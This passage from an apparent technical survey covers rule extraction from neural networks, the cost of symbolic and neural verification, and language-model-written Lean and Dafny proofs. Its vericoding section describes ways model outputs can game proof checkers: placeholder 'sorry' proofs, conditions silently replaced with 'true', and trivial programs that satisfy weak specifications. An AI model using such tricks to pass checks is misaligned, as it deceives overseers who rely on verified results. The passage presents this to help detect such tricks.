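A user can usually raise fidelity by allowing more rules. Craven and Shavlik warn that describing a network closely may take a very large tree, and Towell and Shavlik found that closer copies need many more rules. The rules differ from the network mostly because many weak links add up, as small contributions did in Neural-LP. According to Towell and Shavlik, the only way to limit the kinds of differences is to copy each unit and its links exactly, which would make the rules as hard to read as the network.

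If accuracy is the goal, fewer rules can be better. In July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, extracted rules from two medical classifiers by fitting a decision tree to each network's answers. They then looked for rules they could remove:

| Dataset | Network | All extracted rules | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% accurate | 14 rules, 89% | 4 rules, 92% |
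| Diabetes | 77% accurate | 31 rules, 72% | 8 rules, 73% |

A main test for removing a rule was whether accuracy fell without it. By that test, a rule that reproduces one of the network's errors counts as harmful. The reduced rule sets are good candidates for a readable classifier, but they may describe the original network less well than the full sets. Alsowail and colleagues also compile the rules into a new network that cannot make a prediction outside them. This guarantee does not apply to the original network.

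### Copying a policy into a decision tree: VIPER

A policy is harder to copy than a classifier, because a wrong move can take the copy into situations that it never saw in training. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed for this purpose, deals with the problem in four steps:

1. Let the network play, and record each state and the action it chose.
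2. Train a decision tree on the record, giving more weight to states where more is at stake.
3. Let the tree play, and label the states it reaches with the actions the network would have chosen.
4. Add these to the record, train a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The weight of a state is the difference between two expected rewards:

```
weight = reward if the network plays on − reward after the worst available action
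```

If every action is equally good, the weight is zero, and the tree is not penalized for choosing a different action from the network. Bastani and colleagues show why this is better than counting disagreements. In a task they construct, a policy that differs from the best policy at a single step earns nothing, while another that differs at every step but one earns nearly the full reward, so counting disagreements would rank the worse policy higher.

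The weighting also allows much smaller trees. Bastani and colleagues measured how large a tree had to be to reach a given score in the video game Pong, where 21 is perfect. The older method, DAGGER, counts all disagreements equally.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point took six times as many nodes as a score of 20, even with VIPER.

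The trees were meant to be verified. In a simplified Pong, where the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it never loses. They wrote the tree and the ball's motion as linear equations and inequalities, and checked whether a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again from the new position, so the game never ends.

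Z3, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree to correct a bad move, ran the check again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not have this fault, so extraction introduced it. But Bastani and colleagues could rule out other faults in the tree, and they had no way of knowing whether the network had any. The proof assumes a frictionless game and a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

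Bastani and colleagues' other proofs were narrower. For full Pong they had no equations for the game, so they checked only how far a state could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. On a comparable neural network, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. In cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a three-node tree earned the maximum reward, and Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove that a tree would bring the pole to rest upright. Neither the tree nor the network did this, because the reward required only that the pole not fall, so they had to extract a new tree from a different controller.

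A tree that is easy to verify may still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the conditions behind a VIPER tree's action, but people cannot work through a deep tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not perform as well as possible for their size, so they are larger than they need to be.

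### Turning a network into a Python program

Decision trees have no loops or memory, so they cannot express algorithms such as long addition for numbers of any length. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that extracts Python programs, which can express such algorithms. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

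MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly in tests. It then simplifies the weights while leaving the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. If the hidden states fall into a few tight clusters or onto a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into a lookup table. Finally, it searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them in a loop.

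For the addition of two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into just four clusters. Four clusters correspond to two bits, which turned out to be the output digit and the carry. The core of the resulting program is two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry and a is the output digit. The operator ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program uses the addition method children learn at school, but in base two. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers longer than those in the tests. They wrote this proof by hand.

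Simplifying the weights made the extracted programs much easier to read. Without this step, the program for adding up the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198 and 483, whereas the simplified version stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. In January 2024, the language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the same tasks by writing programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Language models have since become much better programmers, but a program written from examples of a task may not describe how any particular network performs it.

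Michaud and colleagues excluded every task that the networks failed to learn, so the 30 failures were all failures of extraction. In some, noise put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table, and no simple formula fitted it. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of a limited set of states, as when it had to find the most frequent number in a list. MIPS did not succeed far beyond the simplest cases. It extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

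### Rules inside transformers

Current language models are transformers, which use attention to let the computation at one word draw on information from earlier words. Two recent projects have tried to extract programs or rules from transformers.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. They then intervene on the program's parts to find a small subprogram that is enough to produce the behaviour. With small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, the method often recovered simple programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. This is good evidence that some transformers learn short algorithms, but the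 tasks were ones that short algorithms can solve.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied a model trained on ordinary text, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 124 million parameters. They did not try to describe the whole model. They described features, which are patterns of activity that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, picks out from the output of each attention head. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues instead derive three kinds of rules from the weights:

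- A skip-gram rule promotes a feature when one item follows another at any distance. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses it. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" counts against "English".
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. The match was worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules. Absence rules were common even in the first layer, where they affected over a quarter of the features by the paper's lowest estimate. Absence rules are especially useful to an auditor because texts that activate a feature do not show what would have switched it off.

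The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all, which left out weak activations. Half the test cases were positive, whereas most features are inactive in most text, so a rule with few false alarms in the test could produce many in ordinary use. The rules' conclusions are also features, which still have to be interpreted in words.

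The number of rules is another obstacle. GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than today's leading language models, has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, describing the sample alone would take about 1.4 million rules, and these would not cover the layers between the attention layers.

### Interpretable models from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere, possibly in the case that matters. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous convictions,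 simple models often do about as well as complex ones. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies, notes that some researchers consider the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for this reason. It also finds that work on rule extraction has levelled off, while work on models with built-in logic has grown.

Several results above support Rudin's view. Four rules came within two percentage points of a network at diagnosing breast cancer, and a decision tree with a single question balanced a pole. In such cases there is little reason to keep the network.

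Many tasks have no known set of rules that is both small and accurate. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. Even with 9,757 nodes, the tree scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. The logic circuit that classified 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly needed almost 29 million gates. Neural networks became dominant through tasks involving images and ordinary language, where the input has no meaningful columns from which to build short rules. Nobody has found a small set of rules that can do the work of a large language model, though this does not prove that none exists.

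Craven and Shavlik got their best decision trees by extracting them from neural networks. A developer can therefore deploy an interpretable model, as Rudin advises, and still use an opaque network to find it.

### When the program replaces the network

The extracted program's fidelity to the network stops mattering once the program runs in the network's place. Bastani and colleagues proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified Pong game, however often it disagrees with the network. Likewise, the Dafny proof covers the addition program whether or not the network adds every pair of numbers correctly. The network is then only a way of finding the program, which is why some proposals for guaranteed safe AI call for extracting programs from networks and verifying them.

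An extracted program can replace a network only if it performs well enough to use and has a precise specification. Without a specification, the program can be tested but not verified. It is easy to specify that a sum must be correct or that a paddle must never miss, but it is not easy to specify what makes a diagnosis right. Alsowail and colleagues could therefore measure the accuracy of their rules but had no comparable property to prove.

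The program must also replace the whole network. Bastani and colleagues' tree for full Pong receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another component has to extract from the image. If that component outputs the wrong position, the tree can miss the ball even when it applies its rules exactly.

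## Which symbolic checks stay affordable as problems grow

The solver Z3 took less than five seconds to check Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree, but a problem is not easy to solve just because it is symbolic. A computer can apply some rules to millions of facts, yet no known method can answer certain other questions about a single page of rules.

### Five tasks and their worst cases

Computer scientists compare tasks by how the work grows with the size of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the work stays below some fixed power of n. For example, work that grows as n³ increases eightfold when n doubles. With exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, adding one item to the input doubles the work.

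For many problems, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time even if finding one seems to take much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. #P-complete problems ask how many solutions exist, which can be harder than finding one. NP-hard and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete and #P-complete problems, respectively.

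| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a finished proof | A proof and the permitted steps | Valid or invalid | Polynomial in the length of the proof |
| Run fixed rules | Facts | Everything that follows | Polynomial in the number of facts |
| Find an input that breaks a rule | A logical formula | Such an input, or "none exists" | NP-complete |
| Compute an exact probability | A formula and a probability for each fact | One number | #P-complete |
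| Verify a neural network | A network, a range of inputs and a property | "Holds", or a counterexample | NP-complete for a common type of network |

In a simple logical system, each line of a proof must follow from earlier lines by one of a few permitted steps. The checker examines each line once, so a proof with twice as many lines takes about twice as long to check. The difficulty of finding a proof does not affect checking time, but some true statements may have only extremely long proofs, which would be slow to check.

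Running a fixed set of rules also takes polynomial time. With n people, each round of forward chaining tries at most n³ combinations for the grandparent rule, and the number of rounds is limited because there are only n² possible grandparent facts. Moshe Vardi proved the general result for Datalog-style rules in 1982. But the polynomial can still be large, since a rule with ten variables may require trying n¹⁰ combinations. If the rules can grow along with the data, the worst-case time is exponential.

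An auditor usually wants to know about inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a set of rules recommends drug doses from 40 yes-or-no entries in a patient's record. Running the rules on one record is easy, but there are about 1.1 trillion possible records. Checking whether any of them leads to a dangerous dose means asking whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a formula, a problem that Stephen Cook showed in 1971 is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm that a record leads to a dangerous dose by running the rules on it once, but no single record can prove that there are none.

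These are worst cases, and modern solvers often handle large practical formulas by ruling out many combinations at once. Other questions are harder still. Oded Shmueli showed in 1987 that if Datalog rules may refer to themselves, no algorithm can always decide whether two sets of them give the same answers on every dataset.

### Probabilities over uncertain facts

When a neural network supplies the facts, each one comes with a probability. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example. The probabilities of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, and the formula is "(a or b) and (not b, or c)". Four of the eight combinations satisfy it:

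```
a, not b, not c:   0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.3375
a, not b, c:       0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125
a, b, c:           0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125
not a, b, c:       0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125
total                               = 0.475
```

Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that this kind of sum is #P-complete in general. Maene and colleagues prove that the gradients needed for training are just as hard to compute. Even finding an estimate that is probably close, in relative terms, is NP-hard for general formulas. But the probability is easy to approximate when the formula is a list of alternatives, each a plain "and" of facts. That list may be very long.

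DeepProbLog, a logic programming language in which neural networks supply some of the probabilities, computes the exact answer. It compiles the formula into a form that separates the cases. In the example, if b is false, only a matters, and if b is true, only c matters:

```
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475
```

Once a logical formula has been compiled, computing its probability and the gradient of that probability takes time proportional to the size of the compiled form. That form can be exponentially larger than the original formula, so compilation helps only when the formula splits into largely independent parts.

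### Adding numbers read from images

A standard test of these systems is to add two numbers whose digits are given as images. The training label is only the sum, such as 3916 for images of 1720 and 2196, and the system must learn to recognise the digits from it. Two N-digit numbers use 2N images with ten possible readings each, so there are 10^(2N) combinations.

| Digits per number | Combinations | Time to list them at a billion per second |
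|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 | 10³⁰ | About 32 trillion years |

Addition does not require listing every combination of digits. Someone adding on paper works from right to left and needs to remember only whether to carry a 1. A program can do the same with probabilities. In each column it considers 100 pairs of digits, each with and without a carry from the right, for a total of 200 cases. Fifteen columns make 3,000 cases, and the resulting probability is exact. If the program instead assembles each whole number before adding, it hides this column-by-column structure from the solver, which may then have to go through every combination.

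A programmer who knows how addition works can write the program column by column, because only the carry links one column to the next. Many other formulas have no such narrow link between their parts, or none that anyone has found, so researchers use approximations for them.

### What the approximations give up

Scallop, a language based on Datalog, keeps only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, judge it more time-efficient than DeepProbLog, whose underlying language has to search exhaustively. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, explain the method by adding two digits that can each be 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the network gives both images a probability of 0.3 for 0, 0.3 for 1 and 0.4 for 2:

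| Sum | Ways to get it | Exact probability | Probability with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0+0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0+1, 1+0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0+2, 1+1, 2+0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1+2, 2+1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2+2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The most probable sum is 2, but with k = 1 the program chooses 4, because it counts only one way of getting each sum. With k = 3 it would be exact. The error matters less when the network is confident, because one proof then has nearly all the probability. This may be why Richards and colleagues found that k had little or no effect on measures such as robustness in many of their tasks.

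A faster approximation uses the soft logic of ∂ILP, in which "and" multiplies two values. In the formula with a, b and c, this gives "a or b" a value of 0.55 and "not b, or c" a value of 0.925. Their product is 0.509 instead of the correct 0.475, because the method treats the two conditions as independent although both depend on b. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

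Random sampling is correct on average, but it can take an impractical number of samples. Of the 10⁸ combinations for two four-digit numbers, 3,917 add up to 3916, so an untrained network that assigns equal probability to every digit would produce that sum about once in 25,500 samples. With 15-digit numbers, even the most common sum would come up about once in 10¹⁵ samples.

Sampling gets easier as the network learns. When Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit sums, the sampled gradients were useless at first but closely matched the true gradients after about 700 training steps. They also prove that larger problems may never reach this accuracy, because in the worst case sampling works only if the network misclassifies no more than a fixed number of facts, however many the formula contains.

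A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the inference, which is fast but comes without a guarantee. WeightME, by Maene and colleagues, samples only combinations that satisfy the formula. The quality of its gradients is guaranteed under mild assumptions, but finding the samples requires solving NP-hard problems.

Maene and colleagues compared the methods on formulas from three annual solver competitions. They measured how closely the direction of each estimated gradient matched the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match. WeightME averaged 0.72 to 0.82, the product method 0.54 to 0.64, and basic sampling less than 0.04. In a second test, none of the fast methods could consistently optimise 33 formulas that exact solvers can handle comfortably, all with fewer than 1,000 variables.

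None of the NP-hard approximations finished every formula within five minutes per gradient, but the exact solver finished them all. The comparison gave the exact solver an advantage, because it had no time limit and ran only on formulas that existing exact solvers could handle. Still, the result is a good reason to try exact inference first.

### How large a network can a tool verify?

A network verifier has to show that a property holds for every input in a range. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A benchmark in the annual verification competition shows why. It turns logical formulas into small ReLU networks, with inputs between 0 and 1 in place of true and false. One unit can detect a violated condition:

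```
max(0, 1 − x − (1 − y) − z)
```

When the inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 if "x or not y or z" is false, and 0 otherwise. Other units reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every logical formula. In practice, four tools solved all 100 problems in this benchmark, whose formulas had at most 100 variables.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five benchmarks.

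| Network | Parameters | Property | Holds | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
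| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes do not change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first studied these networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

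The size of a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner settled every problem on it. This is partly because the time limits averaged 20 minutes for VGG16 and were 100 seconds for the transformers. The benchmark's designers also removed the transformer problems that a simple method could easily verify. But transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than VGG16, which makes their outputs harder to bound.

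The difficulty of verification also depends on how many ReLU units are undecided, meaning that they could be either on or off for the permitted inputs. If those inputs vary only slightly, most units stay on or stay off throughout, and the verifier can treat them as linear operations. Each undecided unit may force the verifier to split the problem in two, so 30 of them could produce over a billion cases. One benchmark includes networks rewritten to contain more undecided units while computing exactly the same function, and the rewritten networks are harder to verify.

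The image properties are also narrow. The 18 VGG16 results cover changes of between one pixel and all 150,528 pixel values in a few selected photographs, and guarantee nothing about other photographs. Even networks trained for robustness often lack guarantees for slightly changed versions of ordinary test images. One such network classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify the correct label against small changes for only 66.0% of the test images.

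Language models are harder to verify because they have so many possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every sequence. Verification therefore requires a more structured description of the permitted inputs, such as a formal grammar.

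In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify parts of language models one layer at a time. They study simpler replacement networks, whose features people can label, and bound how far these can differ from the original model when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Verifiers cannot yet handle all of GPT-2 small at once, even though it is slightly smaller than VGG16. The layers can be linked only if the possible outputs of each fit within the range of inputs verified for the next. In one example from GPT-2's sixth layer, the verified range was about five times too small.

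### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

People who receive a decision often want to know what would have changed it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares models by how hard it is to compute answers to such questions. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and the applicant asks how few yes-or-no answers would have to change for the loan to be approved. With a decision tree, a computer can visit every branch that ends in approval, count the conditions the applicant fails on each, and take the lowest count. This takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, whereas the same question is NP-complete for a neural network.

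It is also useful to check whether a given set of the applicant's answers guarantees a refusal, whatever the others are. This too takes polynomial time for a decision tree. For a network, it means ruling out a counterexample among all the ways of filling in the remaining answers. But finding the smallest set of answers that guarantees the decision is NP-complete even for a decision tree.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies the related question of how much the application could change and still get the same result. It finds the same division between trees and networks. The network version is in NP because one can guess a changed application and check it by running the network. Running the network is easy, but replacing the guess with a search is hard.

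These results describe how much work a computer must do relative to the size of the model. A person still could not read Bastani and colleagues' 9,757-node tree. A tree can also be far larger than a network that does the same job. To decide whether an odd number of 30 switches are on, an ordinary decision tree needs more than a billion branches, because the answer always depends on every switch. A network needs only about 30 hidden units. If the network were converted into a tree, each question could be answered in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree would be too large to use.

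### Searching, checking and interacting symbols

The computation a method needs therefore depends much more on whether the computer must search for an answer or only check one, and on how many uncertain symbols interact, than on whether the method is symbolic. Fifteen-digit addition is easy when a single carry links neighbouring columns, and a large network is easier to verify when few of its units are undecided. Dose rules with 40 fields are easy to run on one record, but checking them for every possible record requires a search.

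Sometimes the search also produces evidence that makes its answer easy to check. In the verification competition, a tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They don't require a proof when a tool reports "holds". The missing proof matters because verifiers have bugs. Even the winner made one error, on a benchmark designed with hidden counterexamples.

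The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, produced its code over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error. But the organisers could detect a wrong "holds" only if another tool found a counterexample or they already knew the answer. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a proof for every "holds" result as a longer-term goal. The proofs might be very long, but a separate program could check them without relying on the verifier's code.

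## Checking proofs and programs written by language models

In mathematics and some software, language models now write complete proofs, or programs with proofs attached, and a small verifier accepts or rejects each one. This approach has worked for proofs and programs far larger than anything learned with differentiable logic.

### From proof-carrying code to Lean

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula wanted operating systems to run code from strangers safely and at full speed. His method, proof-carrying code, works like this:

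1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The program's author writes a proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host works out from the program and the policy exactly which statement needs a proof.
4. A short checker confirms that the attached proof establishes that statement, and only then does the host run the program.

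The author does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host only has to check it. If someone alters the program on the way, the host rejects it unless the proof still proves the altered version safe.

Proof assistants, programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, divide the work in a similar way. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Its trusted part, the kernel, checks finished proofs, so errors in the tools that help people write proofs don't let a false theorem through. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, see this as the reason Lean suits AI.

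### One theorem, from statement to kernel check

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give a one-line example:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The statement is "2 + 2 = 4". The words "by decide" call a helper program, which builds this proof object:

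```
of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))
```

The kernel then checks the object against the statement:

1. "Eq.refl true" is a proof that true equals true, and "id" passes it on unchanged.
2. "of_decide_eq_true" needs a proof that the calculation "decide (2 + 2 = 4)" equals true, and turns it into a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.
3. The kernel runs the calculation and gets true. The proof from the first step is therefore the one that the second step needs, and the kernel accepts the theorem.

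Suppose a model submits the same object as a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. The calculation now gives false, so the second step needs a proof that false equals true. The object contains no such proof, so the kernel rejects it.

Calculation alone cannot prove a statement about every number, such as 0 + n = n. A proof by induction supplies a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any n into a proof for n + 1. The kernel checks these two objects without testing individual numbers.

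### Why the generator can be large and opaque

∂ILP needs soft truth values because gradient descent has to reach the rule weights through every step of inference. A language model's weights are outside the logic. They determine how likely the model is to write each proof, and the checker gives its verdict afterwards. Developers can use the verdict to discard failed attempts, or return the error message so that the model can try again. They can also use it as a reward in reinforcement learning. If an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then:

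```
gradient of success rate = average of (reward × gradient of log probability of the attempt)
```

The average is over the model's own attempts. Only the model's probabilities have to be differentiable, so the logic can stay crisp and there is no discretization gap. The method also needs little grounding, because each proof step specifies the objects it uses. It is weak on very hard problems, because the gradient is zero if every attempt fails.

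The kernel's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof object, not on what produced the proof, so nobody has to extract rules from the generator or measure their fidelity. The check protects against the generator's mistakes, but not against mistakes in the statement or the kernel, which a more capable model may be better at finding.

### Theorems that AI proved in 2026

Formal proof used to take a lot of effort. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The AI was translating known mathematics into formal language, which is called autoformalization.

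In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also released an internal model's results on open problems, many with Lean versions. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had put to the model. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

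OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* followed on October 26 with three larger results. The dates in the table are from 张 (2026), *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*.

| Result | Proof in ordinary mathematical language | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| The exponential time hypothesis is false | October 16 | October 17 |
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how waves focus | October 18 | October 19 |
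| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory and quantum chromodynamics, which describe the strong nuclear force | September 9 and 18 | October 16 |

Many of the checks in the previous section depend on deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. The first result disproves the hypothesis that, in the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had relied on that hypothesis. Disproving it does not by itself give auditors a faster tool, because finding practical algorithms will take much more research.

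Other groups have produced proofs on a similar scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in November.

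Checking proofs of this size still takes a large computer. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

### Programs that come with proofs

For software, the model receives a specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 such tasks. One is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits, with the units first. The specification defines the value of a list:

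```
value([])      = 0
value(x :: xs) = x + 2 × value(xs)
```

Here x is the first digit and xs is the rest of the list, so the value of [1, 1] is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The function "add" must satisfy two conditions whenever its inputs contain only zeros and ones:

```
add(v1, v2) contains only zeros and ones
value(add(v1, v2)) = value(v1) + value(v2)
```

For the inputs [1, 1] and [1], the output [0, 0, 1] is correct because its value is 4. The output [0, 0, 1, 0] is also acceptable, since the specification does not forbid a useless zero at the end. The proof has to cover lists of any length.

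Bursuc and colleagues tested models without any special training, using the tasks that remained after quality checks. For most tasks, they gave each model five attempts and returned the checker's error messages after each failure. They also searched the answers for tricks, such as the Lean keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

| Language | Tasks collected | Tasks after checks | Success rate |
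|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Verus (for programs in Rust) | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

The Lean set includes about 4,000 tasks from a source that the other sets don't use, so the rates don't cleanly compare the languages. Dafny and Verus also leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to guide more of the proof itself. Anyone who relies on a Dafny result therefore has to trust the solver too, which is much larger than Lean's kernel.

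In DafnyBench, an easier benchmark, the model gets 782 finished programs and only has to restore the missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% for the best single model, and to 96% when counting every program that at least one tested model solved. These figures and those in the table come from the September 2025 benchmark study, a year before AI produced the proofs described above, so they probably understate what models can now do.

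### A sorting program that loses everything

The checker can accept a useless program if the specification leaves something out. Here is a sorting function in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is the specification. It requires every number in the output b to be no larger than the numbers after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof succeeds.

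Adding conditions helps only if they are the right ones. Take the input 3, 1, 3:

| What the specification requires | An output it accepts |
|---|---|
| Sorted | Empty list |
| Sorted, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sorted, same length, same distinct values | 1, 1, 3 |
| Sorted, every value as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3, and nothing else |

The third version looks complete, and a reviewer could easily approve it. One task in the benchmark is to write operations that add items to a heap (a structure for keeping items in order) and remove them, and to prove that removing all the items gives a sorted list. That condition alone has the same flaw, because a heap that lost every item would satisfy it.

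Another kind of error makes a specification vacuous. For example, a specification might constrain a program's behavior only on inputs that are both above and below zero. No such inputs exist, so every program satisfies it.

Bursuc and colleagues looked for weak specifications in their own benchmark. They had used a language model to translate many tasks from one language to another, so they asked a model to compare each translation with its source to catch tricks such as replacing a condition with "true". They then read a random sample themselves and found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. In some, the translation had lost a condition, and in others the human author had never written it. A trivial solution to a weak specification counts as a success in the table above. The checks also removed 1,636 of the 12,504 tasks (13%), but some of these had other faults, such as code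 that did not compile, so 13% is not the rate of weak specifications.

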